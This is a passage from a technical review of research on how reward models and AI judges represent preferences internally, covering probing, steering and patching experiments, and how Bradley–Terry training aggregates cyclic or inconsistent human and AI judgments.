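Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, compared reward models with ordinary chat models. They gave each network one answer at a time and trained classifiers on its final activations to predict human labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With two possible labels per quality, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary chat version. Some of these figures may overstate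 how much the classifiers learned from the activations, because five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if each classifier gave every answer the more common label.

Information affects the score only if it changes the final activations along the score direction. Nadaf measured how closely the directions for six concepts matched the score direction, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The values were 0.25 to 0.34 for the Skywork model and at most 0.08 for ArmoRM. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both had positive values in the Skywork model (0.26 and 0.25), so the measured directions probably share something besides the concepts they are named after.

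None of these studies found a single value that forms early and that later layers pass along unchanged. The results fit better with a score that the network assembles from many properties of the answer, though they don't show where. This doesn't affect whether a reward model has a scale, since a sum of many features is still one number per answer. But the same score can mean different things, because two answers can get it for different reasons, and in ArmoRM the importance of each objective changes with the prompt.

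### Signals that a judge's verdict doesn't show

An AI judge has no layer that outputs a score for each answer, so researchers have to train a probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram did this for 50 open-weight judges, using eight sets of answer pairs labeled with human preferences. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The researchers recorded its activations just before it gave its verdict and trained probes on them to predict which answer people had preferred.

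In the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, the worse answer looks better on the surface. Averaged over both orders of presenting the answers, the judges' verdicts matched the human label only 45.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. A probe on 48 numbers that summarise the activations matched it 84.6% of the time. A simpler probe reached 75.8%. It uses the network's output weights to read a provisional verdict from every layer, then combines them. For a judge with 40 layers, it has only 41 weights to train.

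The probe's 84.6% accuracy could reflect answer length, because the better answers in this set are usually shorter, and a rule that always picks the shorter one is right 79.9% of the time. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. Accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the judges' own verdicts 48.2%. The activations therefore contain some information about quality that length doesn't explain, but much less than the original 84.6% suggests. Other surface features could account for part of what remains.

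The pattern across all eight benchmarks also suggests that length is a factor. The second column shows how well a classifier can predict the human label from length alone.

| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
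| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe has a large advantage only where length is a good predictor of the preferred answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that surface features distort the verdict in these datasets, so it doesn't reflect the good information in the activations. The probe may also be learning which lengths go with the preferred answers. The controls on LLMBar suggest both happen.

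The probe predicts human labels, whereas a scale that governed the judge's choices would predict the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones. The probe's output therefore shouldn't be treated as the judge's utility scale. On LLMBar, the probe does well because it detects information in the activations that the judge's verdicts don't reflect.

The probes also transfer poorly. When the researchers applied a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2, accuracy dropped by 29 points. Training on several datasets together improved accuracy on a new one by only about 3 points. If judges had one general direction for answer quality and the probes had found it, a probe trained on one benchmark should work on the others.

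Mukherjee and Sitaram also identified a direction for length in the judges' activations. Removing it eliminated the judges' bias towards longer answers but did not change their agreement with human labels. If the judges computed a sound score for each answer and then added a bonus for length, we would expect removing the bonus to improve agreement. The result is evidence against that model, although removing a direction can also disrupt other information the network uses.

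The probe can be useful whether or not the judge relies on the same information. The researchers trained a small language model on LLMBar pairs with direct preference optimization. The model picked the better answer in 46.3% of test pairs when trained on one judge's verdicts, 78.7% when trained on the probe's labels, and 82.5% when trained on human labels. There were only 80 test pairs, and the probe needed human labels for its own training.

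### Judges that see one answer at a time

If a judge reads only one answer, its activations can't contain a comparison with another. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate 1,600 news summaries one at a time on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They split the activations just before the rating into sparse features and, for each criterion, kept the 42 to 87 that were more common in either good or bad summaries. They then trained probes on these features to predict experts' ratings.

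In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, the probe agreed with the experts more closely than the judge's own ratings did. The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance, and negative for systematic disagreement. On consistency, for example, Qwen's ratings scored 0.53 and the probe 0.69. The difference was largest for fluency, where Gemma's ratings scored −0.42 and the probe 0.56.

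The fluency result may partly reflect the instructions. The rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, so the judges may have marked them all down. A probe trained on expert ratings would learn to correct for that. To make the comparison fairer, Haldar and colleagues also fitted a probe to the judge's output alone. This improved agreement with the experts, but the probe on the features still agreed with them more. Simple statistics of the text did much worse, with an α of at most 0.14.

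The judges' activations therefore contain information about the quality of a single summary, but that information depends on the criterion. When Haldar and colleagues selected features separately on two halves of the data, the sets for the same criterion overlapped by 86% for Gemma and 83% for Qwen, while the sets for different criteria overlapped by 62% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen. This looks more like several related scales than one general measure of quality. Automatically generated descriptions of Gemma's features mention numbers and code, not summaries, perhaps because the judge was about to output a digit.

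The split between training and test data is a weakness because both contain summaries by the same 16 systems. Which system wrote a summary explains up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the system.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no clear advantage for probes on two sets of Indian-language data in which judges rated single answers (50 judges in one set, 44 in the other). Each set had only 80 human ratings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

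Some evidence suggests that different rating formats draw on the same internal judgment. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked five models for a rating from 1 to 5 and, separately, for a verdict in words such as yes or no. The two formats shared a small set of components in the middle and later layers. A single direction in those layers also worked as a rating without training on human labels, and it usually came within a few points of a trained probe. This direction is closer to what a utility scale would require than a probe fitted to human labels, because the researchers located it through its effect on the model's own output.

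### Why a difference probe can't settle the question

To probe for preferences, researchers often run the network on a prompt twice, once with answer A and once with answer B. They then train a probe on only the difference between the two sets of activations to predict which answer people preferred. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, used such probes to compare six methods of preference-based training. KTO made the preferred answer easier to identify from the activations, while direct preference optimization made it harder in two of three models.

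That is a reasonable use of the design. The trap is to conclude from a successful difference probe that the network represents preference as a comparison. For a linear probe without a constant,

w · (h(A) − h(B)) = w · h(A) − w · h(B)

The first term on the right depends only on A and the second only on B. The probe therefore gives each answer its own score and subtracts one from the other, as a reward model does.

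The probe's success also doesn't show that each answer has its own value, because a probe of this kind can only represent preferences by giving each answer a score. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility scale fits these choices, but the probe will still score all three answers, and the resulting ranking will contradict at least one of the judge's preferences.

The equation holds only if the network processes the answers separately. Mukherjee and Sitaram took activations from a point after both answers, where the network may already have compared them, so their probes could be responding to that comparison.

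### From 95.2% to about 65%

Kirin (2026) made this mistake in the first version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* and corrected it in the third. The study uses Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. In the first version, a small network that took the activations for a pair of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time. A linear difference probe reached 84.5%, but a probe that labelled each reply on its own scored only 21.75%. Kirin concluded that the model stores preference mainly as a comparison.

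None of these figures proved reliable. The 95.2% came from a test in which the preferred reply was always first, and the small network had learned to favour the first reply. When Kirin repeated the test on the full set, accuracy was 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. Combining the scores from both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

The linear probes' training data leaked information about their test data. Each pair produced two rows for the difference probe, h(A) − h(B) and its mirror image h(B) − h(A), and a random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A linear probe that fits one row automatically fits the other. The probe for single replies had a related problem, because a test reply's partner was often in the training set, with the same conversation but the opposite label. The probe tended to give the test reply its partner's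 label, which pushed accuracy far below chance. Kirin had taken this low accuracy as evidence that single replies carry no value of their own.

The second version fixed both problems but cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical. Another 34 were already identical, and Kirin counted all 649 as errors, which made the difference probe look four to five points worse than it was.

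With all three corrections, the difference probe picks the preferred reply in 61.5% of pairs and the probe trained on single replies in 60.8%. The gap is within sampling error. We would expect similar accuracy, since both probes score each reply separately and differ only in how Kirin trained them. Picking the longer reply would be right 51.8% of the time, so the activations contain some information about people's preferences, though these probes can't extract much.

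To test for a real comparison between replies, Kirin trained two small nonlinear networks on the same activations. The first scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other. The second takes both replies' activations together, so its output can depend on how they relate. The first reached 64.9% and the second 65.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, which counts as unresolved under a rule Kirin fixed in advance. Two secondary comparisons gave differences of −0.3 and 0.0 points.

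Separate scores captured nearly everything these networks could find. But the data have only two replies per conversation, so they can't contain a preference cycle, and a comparison would have had few chances to outperform separate scores. Ouro also only read each reply, and people supplied the labels, so it wasn't acting as a judge.

### Tests that could tell the difference

A more informative test would use activations that can't contain a comparison. AI judges usually process text from left to right, so their activations at the end of the first answer can't depend on the second. Researchers could pair the same first answer with many different second answers and train a probe on those activations to predict how often the judge chooses the first. If the probe worked on new answers to new prompts, the activations would contain information about how well each answer tends to fare before any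 comparison took place. Presenting each item alone, as Haldar and colleagues did with answers and Mazeika and colleagues did when training probes on outcomes, also rules out a comparison. However, a judge may process an answer differently when its prompt says that a second one will follow.

The judge's activations on the second answer can depend on the first, which allows a further check. Researchers could keep the second answer fixed and replace a weak first answer with a strong one. If the judge computes a separate value for each answer, some direction in the activations should give the second answer the same score in both cases. If every direction that predicts the verdict shifts when the first answer changes, the activations on the second answer hold only a comparison.

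These probes should be trained to predict the judge's own choices rather than human labels, and their accuracy should be compared with baselines that don't use the judge's activations. If a judge prefers long answers with headings, any representation of length and formatting will predict many of its choices. Researchers could use simple text statistics as one baseline and, as another, a probe on a different language model given the same answer without a prompt to judge it. Each test pair should contain two answers to the same prompt, so that information about the topic doesn't help. If the judge's activations predict its choices no better than these baselines do, the probe may be relying on information about the answer's content that would be present even if the judge computed no value.

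The most revealing cases would be triples on which a judge reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because giving each answer its own score can't produce such a cycle. If a probe on activations recorded after the judge has read both answers could predict the direction of these cycles in new triples, the activations would contain information about the pair that separate scores can't express. The probe would have to be simple, since a flexible one could learn to compare the answers itself.

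## Does an internal value cause the choice?

A probe that predicts a model's choices may have found information that the model doesn't use to choose. To find out whether an internal value causes the choice, researchers have to change the value and see whether the choice changes too.

### Two kinds of intervention

In steering, researchers take a direction v, often the weights of a probe, and add a multiple of it to the activations at certain tokens in one layer:

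h → h + c · v

The remaining layers then run as usual. If v represents the value of an option, a positive c on that option's tokens should make the model choose it more often, and a negative c less often. Adding a large vector in any direction can disrupt a network, so the experiment needs a control that adds a vector of the same size in a random direction.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Researchers run the network on one prompt that produces a behaviour and on another that doesn't, then repeat the second run with some activations from the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* measures the effect as the share of the gap between the two runs that the copy closes:

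(second run with the copy − second run) / (first run − second run)

Suppose the log odds of choosing answer A are 2 in the first run and −1 in the second. If copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second raises the second run's log odds to 1, the copy has closed two thirds of the gap.

Steering shows that shifting activations along a direction affects later layers, but the network may not rely on that direction in ordinary use. Removing the direction tests whether it does. Patching uses activations that the network itself produced in another run, but it transfers everything that differs between the two runs at that point, which may be much more than a value.

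### Choosing between tasks

The task-choice experiments in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* are the most direct test. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues ran them on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, with 6,000 tasks that included everyday requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics problems and requests for help with crimes.

The probe was trained on each model's activations at the end of prompts that contained only one task. On tasks outside the training set, its predictions correlated with the utilities fitted to the model's choices at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

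To check how much of this accuracy came from the tasks' content, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the output of a text encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. The probes on Gemma and Qwen did better than this baseline, and by a wider margin on new topics. The activations therefore contain information about the models' preferences that the encoder's output lacks. The comparison is imperfect because a probe on an encoder can also learn to recognise which texts are generally appealing.

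### Raising one task and lowering the other

In the steering experiment, Gilg and colleagues put two tasks in one prompt. At layer 23 of Gemma, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task's tokens and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. The vector they added or subtracted was at most 6% of the average activation size. At the largest size, Gemma chose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe's direction worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other benign.

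The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, and 38 of the 150 test pairs contained a task they had also used to choose the layer. Neither could plausibly have produced an effect this large.

Steering only one of the two tasks moved the choice rate about half as far as steering both. With two benign tasks, lowering one could make Gemma reject it every time, but raising one barely helped. This doesn't fit the simplest account, in which steering adds a fixed amount to a task's value and the network subtracts one value from the other. Raising one task would then have the same effect as lowering the other by the same amount. Gilg and colleagues suggest that most benign tasks already have values near the top of the range, leaving little room to raise them. If so, equal amounts of steering don't produce equal changes in value, and the experiment can't show whether Gemma's internal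 values form an interval scale.

The same method failed on Qwen, even though Qwen's probe predicted utilities more accurately than Gemma's. Steering moved Qwen's choice rate by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, and steering up to 40 times as strongly didn't help much. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its parts, and steering along one direction tends to be weaker in models with this design. Despite these limits, the result clearly shows that a probe can predict choices well and give almost no control over them.

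### Removing the direction

Gilg and colleagues removed this direction from every token, and 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same, even when they removed it at layer 23, where steering worked best. If Gemma relied on this one direction, removing it should have disrupted its choices. Surprisingly, removing a random direction changed more of them, between 4% and 25%, although a random direction normally holds only a tiny share of the activations.

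One explanation is that the network stores the same information in several places. When the researchers removed the direction and trained a new probe on what was left, it predicted utilities for new tasks almost as well as the original probe, but did much worse on new topics. The original direction was therefore the only one they found that carried a general value. Gemma may usually choose by combining many signals about particular kinds of task, and respond to the general direction only when steering makes it unusually strong. The experiments show that a value direction can control the choice, even though Gemma can choose without it.

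### How the choice reaches the output

Gilg and colleagues also used patching, with two prompts that listed the same two tasks in opposite orders. They copied the activations at the end of one prompt into the other and checked whether Gemma's choice changed. Copying all layers changed the choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. Copying a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed more than half the choices from layers 28 to 34, and stopped working at layer 35.

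Steering on the tasks' tokens works in earlier layers (17 to 26). Together, the two results suggest that Gemma evaluates the tasks first, stores a choice at the end of the prompt, and then reads that choice to write its answer.

The patch could transfer a position, such as "the second one", or a particular task. To distinguish these, the researchers repeated the experiment on a smaller set of prompts, where the ordinary patch changed 84% of choices. It still changed 75% when they renamed the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2, but only 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) draws a similar distinction for multiple-choice questions, using some prompts that swap the letter of the correct answer and others that swap its content.

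Gilg and colleagues conclude that the activations hold both the position and the identity of the preferred task. The claim about identity is less certain, because if Gemma preferred the same task in both orders, a signal for that task would leave the choice unchanged and couldn't explain why it flipped. Whether the activations hold position alone or both, the patch copies a decision, which doesn't show that the network first computed a separate value for each task.

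### One direction, different preferences

A language model's preferences change with the character, or persona, it plays. Changing the persona is therefore another way to separate a task's value from its content, because the model's evaluation can change while the task stays the same.

In the simplest version, Gilg and colleagues added a sentence such as "You adore cheese" to the prompt. On tasks about the subject of that sentence, changes in the probe's scores correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the models' choices. In another version, they edited one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to make the character love or hate a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task about that subject had the largest score change among 50 tasks.

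The researchers also tested a more drastic change, a persona that enjoys cruelty. They took 500 harmful requests, each with a benign counterpart, and wrote the start of a compliant reply to both versions. The probe scored the harmful versions 4.5 points lower than the benign ones with no persona, but 1.2 points higher with the cruel persona. The text encoder's scores moved in the same direction but did not reverse. The probe's scores reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the reply. Elsewhere the gap narrowed without changing sign.

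They also fitted separate utilities for six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the cruel character. The cruel character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, but a probe trained on the default assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. This is weak, but a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have given a negative correlation. Steering along the assistant's direction moved the choice rate from about 5% to about 95% on average across the six personas. Steering could also make the cruel character choose benign tasks, so the direction doesn't simply make the model follow its persona more closely.

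The direction therefore seems to represent how good a task is for the character Gemma is currently playing, so a task's value depends on the rest of the prompt. If the same is true of an AI judge, two prompts with different criteria could produce two different scales, each consistent on its own. Values that shift with context could also give a single model the several rankings that Chawla and colleagues propose.

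The personas don't fully share a representation of value. When a probe trained on one persona was applied to another, its predictions correlated more with the first persona's utilities (0.67 on average) than with the second's (0.43). And when the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, instead of describing the character in the prompt, probes hardly transferred between the original and the retrained model (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05). A value direction found in one version of a model may therefore be useless after further training.

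### Preferences that fail as incentives

If a model values an outcome, we might expect it to work harder to bring that outcome about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models' fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They were also sensible, in that saving more people or animals of the same kind almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

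The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and English translations of Chinese passages. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. For every comparison, a model wrote two texts, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

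Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons with the same kinds of writing to check that the judges could detect a difference in effort. One compared prompts with and without a plea for maximum effort. Another compared calling the model "world-class" with calling it "skilled". The last compared a promise to fund something harmful with a competition that had no sponsor. The table shows how often the first version in each row won, leaving out ties.

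| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility against low-utility outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against none | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

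None of the 28 combinations of model and writing task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome, while the plea for effort produced a reliable advantage in 25 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect of utility runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any advantage is small. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-utility outcomes ended in a tie, which also suggests that the texts were very similar.

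Zhou and Ackerman tested several explanations for the null result. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The models also hadn't reached the limit of their ability, since the plea for effort easily produced better texts than the prospect of winning funding for a children's hospital. Texts written for a high-utility outcome were no better than the hospital texts.

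The results for harmful outcomes show that the promised outcome can affect a model's writing. They are weaker evidence about utility, because Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the worse texts may be a mild form of refusal. Most outcomes in the main comparison were good, such as saving lives, and gave the models no such reason to refuse.

These results are compatible with the steering experiment. A network could compute the value of an outcome when a prompt asks it to choose, and never use that value when it writes an essay. Developers train models to write well whatever is at stake, so training has given them little incentive to write better for prizes they prefer. But the null result does limit what we can infer from a good utility fit, which summarises choices in one kind of prompt and doesn't show that the model will pursue the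 same things elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did match their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

An AI judge only has to choose, so its values don't need to work as incentives. A model that ranks a certain kind of answer highly as a judge may not produce that kind of answer when it writes.

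### From choosing tasks to judging answers

The task experiments show that a language model can represent, on an option's own tokens, how good that option is, and that later layers can turn this into a choice. They don't show that the same happens when a judge compares two answers to one question. A task's "value" might also partly reflect the model's willingness to comply. But it is more than a sign that a request is harmless, because the value direction hardly changed when Gilg and colleagues refitted it without a set of requests designed to provoke refusals.

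The probe trained on task choices also separated true statements from false ones. On Gemma, the average scores of the two groups were 1.9 standard deviations apart. If the probe's direction tracks correctness as well as appeal, a judge could use it to compare answers. But the probe on the text encoder separated the two groups about as well, so the separation needn't involve any evaluation by Gemma.

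Feldhus and colleagues ran the closest experiments on judging itself, using models that rate one text at a time. They averaged the difference in activations between paired prompts that led to high and low ratings. When they added twice this difference to the components used for both ratings and yes-or-no verdicts, ratings moved towards the top of the five-point scale. The difference computed from grammar judgments raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating on a logical entailment test from 2.75 to 4.94, and also raised ratings of RewardBench answers to nearly 5. In a control on Gemma-3-12B, adding random vectors of the same size lowered the ratings in all 20 runs.

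The direction works across very different subjects, as a general value should, but it might only encode "write a high number". Consistent with that, a direction taken from yes-or-no verdicts on sentence similarity failed to raise ratings of the same sentences. Feldhus and colleagues attribute this to the last layers, which turn a judgment into a particular kind of answer. To test this, they copied activations from prompts with a top rating into prompts that called for a verdict in words. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the verdict to the positive one at least 99% of the time on four of five datasets, and the model never answered with a number. In the other four models, it changed at most half of the verdicts in 17 of 19 cases. The evidence for a value that doesn't depend on the answer format is therefore strong in one small model and mixed in the rest.

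Mukherjee and Sitaram intervened on 41 judges that compare two answers. Disabling a few attention heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. Disabling heads picked on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. Position bias thus seems to have a partly separate mechanism, as we'd expect if a judge added a bonus for position to some other comparison. But this doesn't show that the other comparison is between two values. Steering along directions for surface features such as length also changed the verdict in about 67% of cases. These directions describe known biases, and the researchers didn't derive them from the judge's overall preferences. They say they haven't shown which information a judge used to reach its verdict.

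### An experiment that would close the gap

None of these studies fitted a direction to a judge's own choices and then changed the activations along that direction for one of two competing answers. To do this, researchers could first have a judge compare many answers to the same prompts, showing each pair in both orders, and fit a score to each answer from its choices. They would then train a probe with weights w to predict these scores from the activations at the end of each answer. The probe's output would be the answer's supposed internal value.

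The test would give answer A the internal value of another answer, D, while the judge compares A with a rival:

h(A) → h(A) + ( w · h(D) − w · h(A) ) · w / |w|²

The intervention changes A's activations only along the probe's direction, by just enough to make the probe's output for A equal its output for D. If the judge chooses by comparing internal values, A should now win as often as D does against every rival. Suppose A has a Bradley–Terry score of 0, D has a score of 2, and the rivals are B, with a score of 1, and C, with a score of 3. The change should add 2 to A's log odds of beating each rival, raising its win rate from 26.9% to 73.1% against B and from 4.7% to 26.9% against C. If the judge instead compares answers point by point, the same change might help A against B but not against C.

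Lowering B's value by 2 should help A exactly as much as raising A's value by 2. Gemma's choices between benign tasks lacked this symmetry. The result should also hold whether A comes first or second. The fitted values determine the size of the push, so the researchers couldn't tune it after seeing the results. They would need to compare the effect with the effects of pushing along a random direction and a direction for length. They would also need to remove the value direction, along with any others that carry the same information, and check whether the judge's choices become less predictable.

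A reward model would be easier to test because it outputs a score, so researchers wouldn't need repeated choices to measure the effect. Nadaf's library can copy activations between the better and the worse answer. Copying from the worse into the better shows which components are necessary for the preference, and copying the other way shows which are sufficient. Changing only the value in a middle layer would avoid also copying information about the other answer's wording. If the final score then moved by the full difference between the two answers' scores, for any answer to any prompt, the network would have computed its value by that layer. If it moved by only part of the difference, later layers must be using other information about the answer.

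## What does a reward model learn from judgments that no single scale fits?

Even when an AI judge's choices don't fit any scale, a reward model trained on them gives each answer one score. Those scores can depend on things unrelated to the answers' quality, such as which pairs the judge compared.

### Three rankings that form a cycle

Suppose a judge ranks three answers to a prompt as A, B, C on a third of its calls, as B, C, A on another third, and as C, A, B on the rest. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Three equally large groups of people, each holding one of these rankings, would produce the same labels.

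If the training data contain all three pairs equally often, Bradley–Terry training gives the answers equal scores, because each answer wins as often as it loses. Random coin tosses would lead to the same scores, so the scores can't be used to tell a strong cycle from indifference.

The scores change when some pairs are more common than others. The table gives the best-fitting scores with unlimited data. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the fit, so here they are shifted to average zero.

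| Share of A–B, B–C and C–A pairs | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tied |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0 | A, C, B |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 | B, A, C |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | −0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | C, B, A |

When A–B pairs dominate, the fit puts A well above B. It puts C halfway between them, because C beats A as often as it loses to B. The resulting order, A, C, B, matches the majority on the common pair but contradicts it on the other two. It matches fewer of the training labels (60%) than the order A, B, C would (63%), because Bradley–Terry training maximises the probability of the labels rather than the number of labels the ranking matches.

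Even the smallest excess of A–B pairs produces the order A, C, B, though with smaller gaps. The effect on a trained language model can be large. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give each answer, and the penalty for drifting from its starting point has a weight of 0.1. Training then makes it give A 94% of the time if the data contain mostly A–B pairs, and B 94% of the time if they contain mostly B–C pairs, even though the judge is the same.

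### When some differences are harder to see

A reward model can also learn the wrong order from choices that contain no cycle at all. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies human labellers who notice some differences between answers more easily than others. In this model,

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The values are the ones the labeller would settle on after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number that can differ from pair to pair. The default covers influences such as presentation order.

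If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, Bradley–Terry training recovers the values up to a change of unit. If attention varies, the log odds around a loop of comparisons usually don't sum to zero. When they don't, no set of scores fits them exactly, and Xing proves that training settles on a compromise. When choice rates are close to 50%, the learned scores are approximately those that HodgeRank would find if it weighted each pair by its share of the data. The result is a projection, which discards the cyclic part of the log odds.

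In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C have considered values of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. This could happen if B states a fact that C gets wrong and A never mentions, so that reading B and C together exposes C's error. The better answer wins most of the comparisons in every pair. But if each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B above A. This happens because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

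More labels of the same kind wouldn't correct this. An even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good or that labellers can't see the difference, and choice rates alone don't distinguish these cases. Even when researchers know how attentive the labellers are, halving that attention quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to find out which answer is better when signals are weak.

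Xing looked for the predicted misfit in 15,001 human votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs of AI systems. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in data simulated from a Bradley–Terry model (p = 0.008). So a single score per system doesn't fit exactly, but the misfit is small. Attention may not be the cause, since pooling votes across many people and prompts can also create cycles. The excess was largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematics, where errors can also be hard to spot.

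### Pooling people and criteria

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the labeller was or which criterion they applied. If an AI judge has several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues propose, the ranking it used on a given call is also hidden context.

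Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair of answers is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, after a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival a voter ranks below them.

The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins must add up to its observed wins, or changing its score would improve the fit:

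Σ σ( r(A) − r(other) ) = Σ p(A, other)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the sums run over all the other answers. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with more observed wins must have the higher score. In the cyclic example, every answer has an average win rate of 50%, which explains the tie. In Xing's example, B averages 64% and A averages 60%.

The Borda count can differ from average utility because it depends on how often people prefer an answer, not on how much they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 3.2 units, but the answer that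 mentions the grants wins only 20% of comparisons, so the trained chatbot leaves them out.

The Borda count and average utility rank answers the same way if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer's utility. Outside such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. The Borda count can also be the better guide, because it gives less weight to extreme utilities and so protects the majority from a small group with very intense preferences.

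Their experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above a safe one on 52.4% of these prompts, and the model trained on harmlessness did so on only 3.7%. But the harmlessness model's accuracy at picking the more helpful reply was 49.5%, about chance. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply higher on 25.1% of the jailbreaks and picked the more helpful reply with 68.2% accuracy.

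Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a range of possible scores for each answer. When the data mixed the two criteria, the ranges were wider relative to the differences between answers. Ranking answers by the low end of the range reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the better version, with a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. A reward model can retain some of the disagreement in its data, and developers can use that information to avoid answers that do badly on one criterion.

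### Where the Borda comparison stops

Average win rates explain the order of the learned scores but not their sizes. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) credit the link between Bradley–Terry and Borda to Anderson and colleagues, who proved it in 2009 for voters who rank every candidate. Holliday and colleagues then examine what happens after penalised training, which uses the sizes of the gaps between scores.

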